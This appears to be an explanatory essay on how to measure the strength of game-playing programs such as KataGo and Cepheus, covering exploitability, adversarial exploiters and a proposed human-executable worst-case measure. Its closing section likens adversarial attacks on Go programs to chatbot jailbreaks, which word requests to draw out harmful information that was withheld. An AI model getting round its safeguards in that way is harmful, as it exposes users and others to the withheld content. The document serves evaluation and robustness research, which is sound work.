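- The program never does much worse than an ordinary person would in its place. This is human robustness, and KataGo fails it too.
- The program is less exploitable than the best human players. Nobody can say whether this is true of KataGo, because the human figure is unknown.

The limit poker program Cepheus is at most 1 mbb/h more exploitable than any human. This bound requires no measurement of human play, because no player's exploitability can be lower than zero.

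### Is the less exploitable player always stronger?

Ranking players by exploitability does not reliably identify the strongest, because a player can lose on average to a more exploitable opponent. This happens even in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose one player uses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and another always plays paper. The first player's exploitability is 0.1 and the second's is 1, the highest possible, but the second player beats the first by an average of 0.1 a game.

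Exploitability only limits a player's average loss. In a game whose value is zero, a player with exploitability ε loses at most ε per game on average against any opponent, but it can still lose to one that is much more exploitable.

The same result occurs with real poker programs. Rockhopper, for example, finished ahead of Hyperborean.IRO, which was much less exploitable. Cepheus is almost unbeatable head to head, but one of its creators suggested that a professional might win more from a beginner than it does. If so, the professional would be the stronger player against beginners in the sense that matters to the people playing.

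One player is unconditionally stronger than another only if it does at least as well against every possible opponent and better against some, which game theorists call dominance. Dominance is rare between sensible strategies, because a strategy that wins the most from one kind of opponent usually wins less than it could from another. Low exploitability is strong evidence that nobody can beat a player by much, but weak evidence of how much that player will win from its opponents.

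In Go the ranking fails for a different reason, which is that exploitability hardly separates a champion from a beginner.

### The worst result a person could bring about

Average-case strength leaves out opponents who study the program, and exploitability includes opponents that no human could imitate, so a claim that a program surpasses humans needs a notion between the two. The definition below is a proposal and has no settled name in the literature.

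Let H be the set of strategies that a person of a stated level of skill could learn from stated materials in a stated time, and then carry out without help during the game. Then

human-executable worst case of a = min over b in H of u(a, b).

The set H is smaller than the set of all strategies but includes more than the ways people currently play. It follows that

min over all b of u(a, b) ≤ min over b in H of u(a, b) ≤ average of u(a, b) over people whose strategies are in H.

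A program does no better against people who have prepared for it than it does on average against people in general, and no worse than it would against a perfect opponent.

KataGo's middle value is close to its lower one. With a win counting as 1, the version that Pelrine played scored 1 out of 15, or about 0.07. A strong amateur who has studied the exploiter's games can therefore hold that version to about 0.07, and probably to no more than 0.32 if Pelrine was lucky.

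No-limit poker programs may have large weaknesses that people cannot exploit. Local best response won more than 3,000 mbb/h from the 2016 competition programs, but it had to update the probabilities of more than a thousand pairs of cards after every action, which nobody can do at a poker table. A person might be able to exploit some of the weaknesses with a simple rule, such as using bet sizes that the program was not prepared for, but how much this would win is unknown.

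Calculating exploitability settles the matter when it is possible. Cepheus, for example, cannot lose more to a strategy in H than it loses to its best response. Otherwise researchers have to test people. A test could work like this:

1. Train several exploiters against the program.
2. Give their games to human players at different levels of skill.
3. Let the players study for a fixed time and practise against the program.
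4. Have them play it without a computer, under normal time limits, and record the lowest score that the program gets against any of them.

The work on KataGo came close to this, except that the team's own expert was the only person to study the games and then play a full series. With players of several ranks, the test would also show how much skill the attack requires. Like other tests of exploitability, it can show that a program is exploitable but not that it isn't, because the players may fail to find a method that exists.

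The human-executable worst case depends on whether a human opponent can bring about the program's mistake, whereas human robustness depends on whether a person in the program's position would avoid it. Suppose an attack needs calculations that only a computer can do, but the program's fatal move is one that any amateur would avoid. The program then fails the test of human robustness, but the attack does not lower its human-executable worst case.

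"Could learn" is vague on its own, since a talented person with ten years to spare might learn almost anything, but stating the skill, the materials and the time removes most of the vagueness. Tseng and colleagues had the same problem with "human having ordinary skill in the art", a phrase from patent law, and suggest separate versions of their test for laypeople, experts and world champions.

Another objection is that H, the set of strategies humans can execute, grows. When Pelrine learned the ring attack, KataGo's human-executable worst case stayed the same and only people's knowledge of it changed. But a better teaching method or a clearer description of an attack would bring new strategies within human reach, so any figure for this worst case should be reported with a date.

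The definition also does not depend on whether the winner deserves credit. If two odd opening moves made a champion play at random, a player who used them would deserve little praise, but the champion's human-executable worst case would still be very poor.

### Which measure suits which use

The table matches four uses of a game program with the measure that seems most useful for each. The pairings are a judgement, not a published standard.

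| Use | What the user needs to know | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| A contest against people who can prepare | Whether any entrant could learn to beat it | Human-executable worst case |
| Analysing one's own games | How often it is right about the positions the user asks about | Average accuracy over those positions |
| Playing poker for money | Likely winnings, and the most that a prepared opponent could take | Average-case strength, with a limit on exploitability |
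| Facing hostile users | How cheaply someone could make it fail | Exploitability, or the computing needed to find an exploit |

Match results are only an indirect guide for someone analysing their own games, because the program's own moves might never lead to the positions they ask about. Analysis is the only use for which the strictest standard, an optimal move in every legal position, would be worth having. KataGo does not meet this standard when large rings appear, but these are so rare that they will seldom mislead most users.

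In poker, the right balance between average-case strength and exploitability depends on who the program might play. Exploitability matters less for a program that plays strangers online for a few hands each than for one that plays the same professionals for 20 days.

Unlike contest players, hostile users can use a computer throughout, so the limits of human memory and calculation do not protect the program. Wang and colleagues point out that someone could also develop an attack on an open-source program and then use it against a closed one. Pelrine did something similar when he used a method learned from games against KataGo to beat Leela Zero.

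### What a claim has to state

"KataGo is superhuman" cannot be checked as it stands, because it leaves out details that change the answer. A checkable claim should specify:

- the opponents, by name, rating or method of selection
- what they know about the program, from nothing at all to a full copy that they can query
- whether either side can learn or change its strategy between games
- the time limits, the amount of search, and any handicap.

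Two claims about KataGo's 2022 network, playing at 4,096 visits a move, are compatible and probably both true. The first is that it would win at least 90% of even games against any professional who has not studied the ring attack. The second is that a 6 dan amateur who has studied the attack, and who has no computer during the game, would win most even games against it. The first claim depends on chains of ratings, because professionals have not played long series of even games against that network. Games against similar but not identical programs support the second.

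The Generals.io paper by Straka and colleagues meets most of these requirements because it names the ladder, the period and the records that justify the word "superhuman". Readers can therefore see that the claim does not cover an opponent trained to beat the agent. The match between Shin Jinseo and KataGo lasted only three games, but its result is useful because the handicap and time limits were published.

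### Outside games

In the Scientific American article, Gleave compares Go programs with chatbots, which users can sometimes "jailbreak" by wording a request so that the chatbot gives harmful information it was trained to withhold. He argued in 2024 that if researchers could not remove such a weakness in a domain as simple as Go, they had little prospect of doing so for chatbots in the near term. The comparison supports his point because defence should be easier in Go, which has few legal moves, a clear winner and programs far above human level. But a chatbot's developers can change it at any time, add separate filters or block an account, while KataGo has no such protection during a game. Huan Zhang, a computer scientist quoted in the same article, thought the main lesson was that we do not fully understand the systems we build, rather than that people keep some lasting advantage over them.

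In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of language model benchmarks, arguing that most measure a model's ceiling, or what it can do at its best, and hide its floor, or what it can do every time. Their test has 544 questions that are easy for people, in groups of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Part of this drop is inevitable, since getting several answers right is harder than getting one right. The questions are also harder for models than a random sample of easy questions would be, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong. But nobody searched for new questions to defeat each finished model, as the exploiter did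 with KataGo. The floor in this test is therefore an average under strict scoring, and a determined attacker could probably push a model below it.
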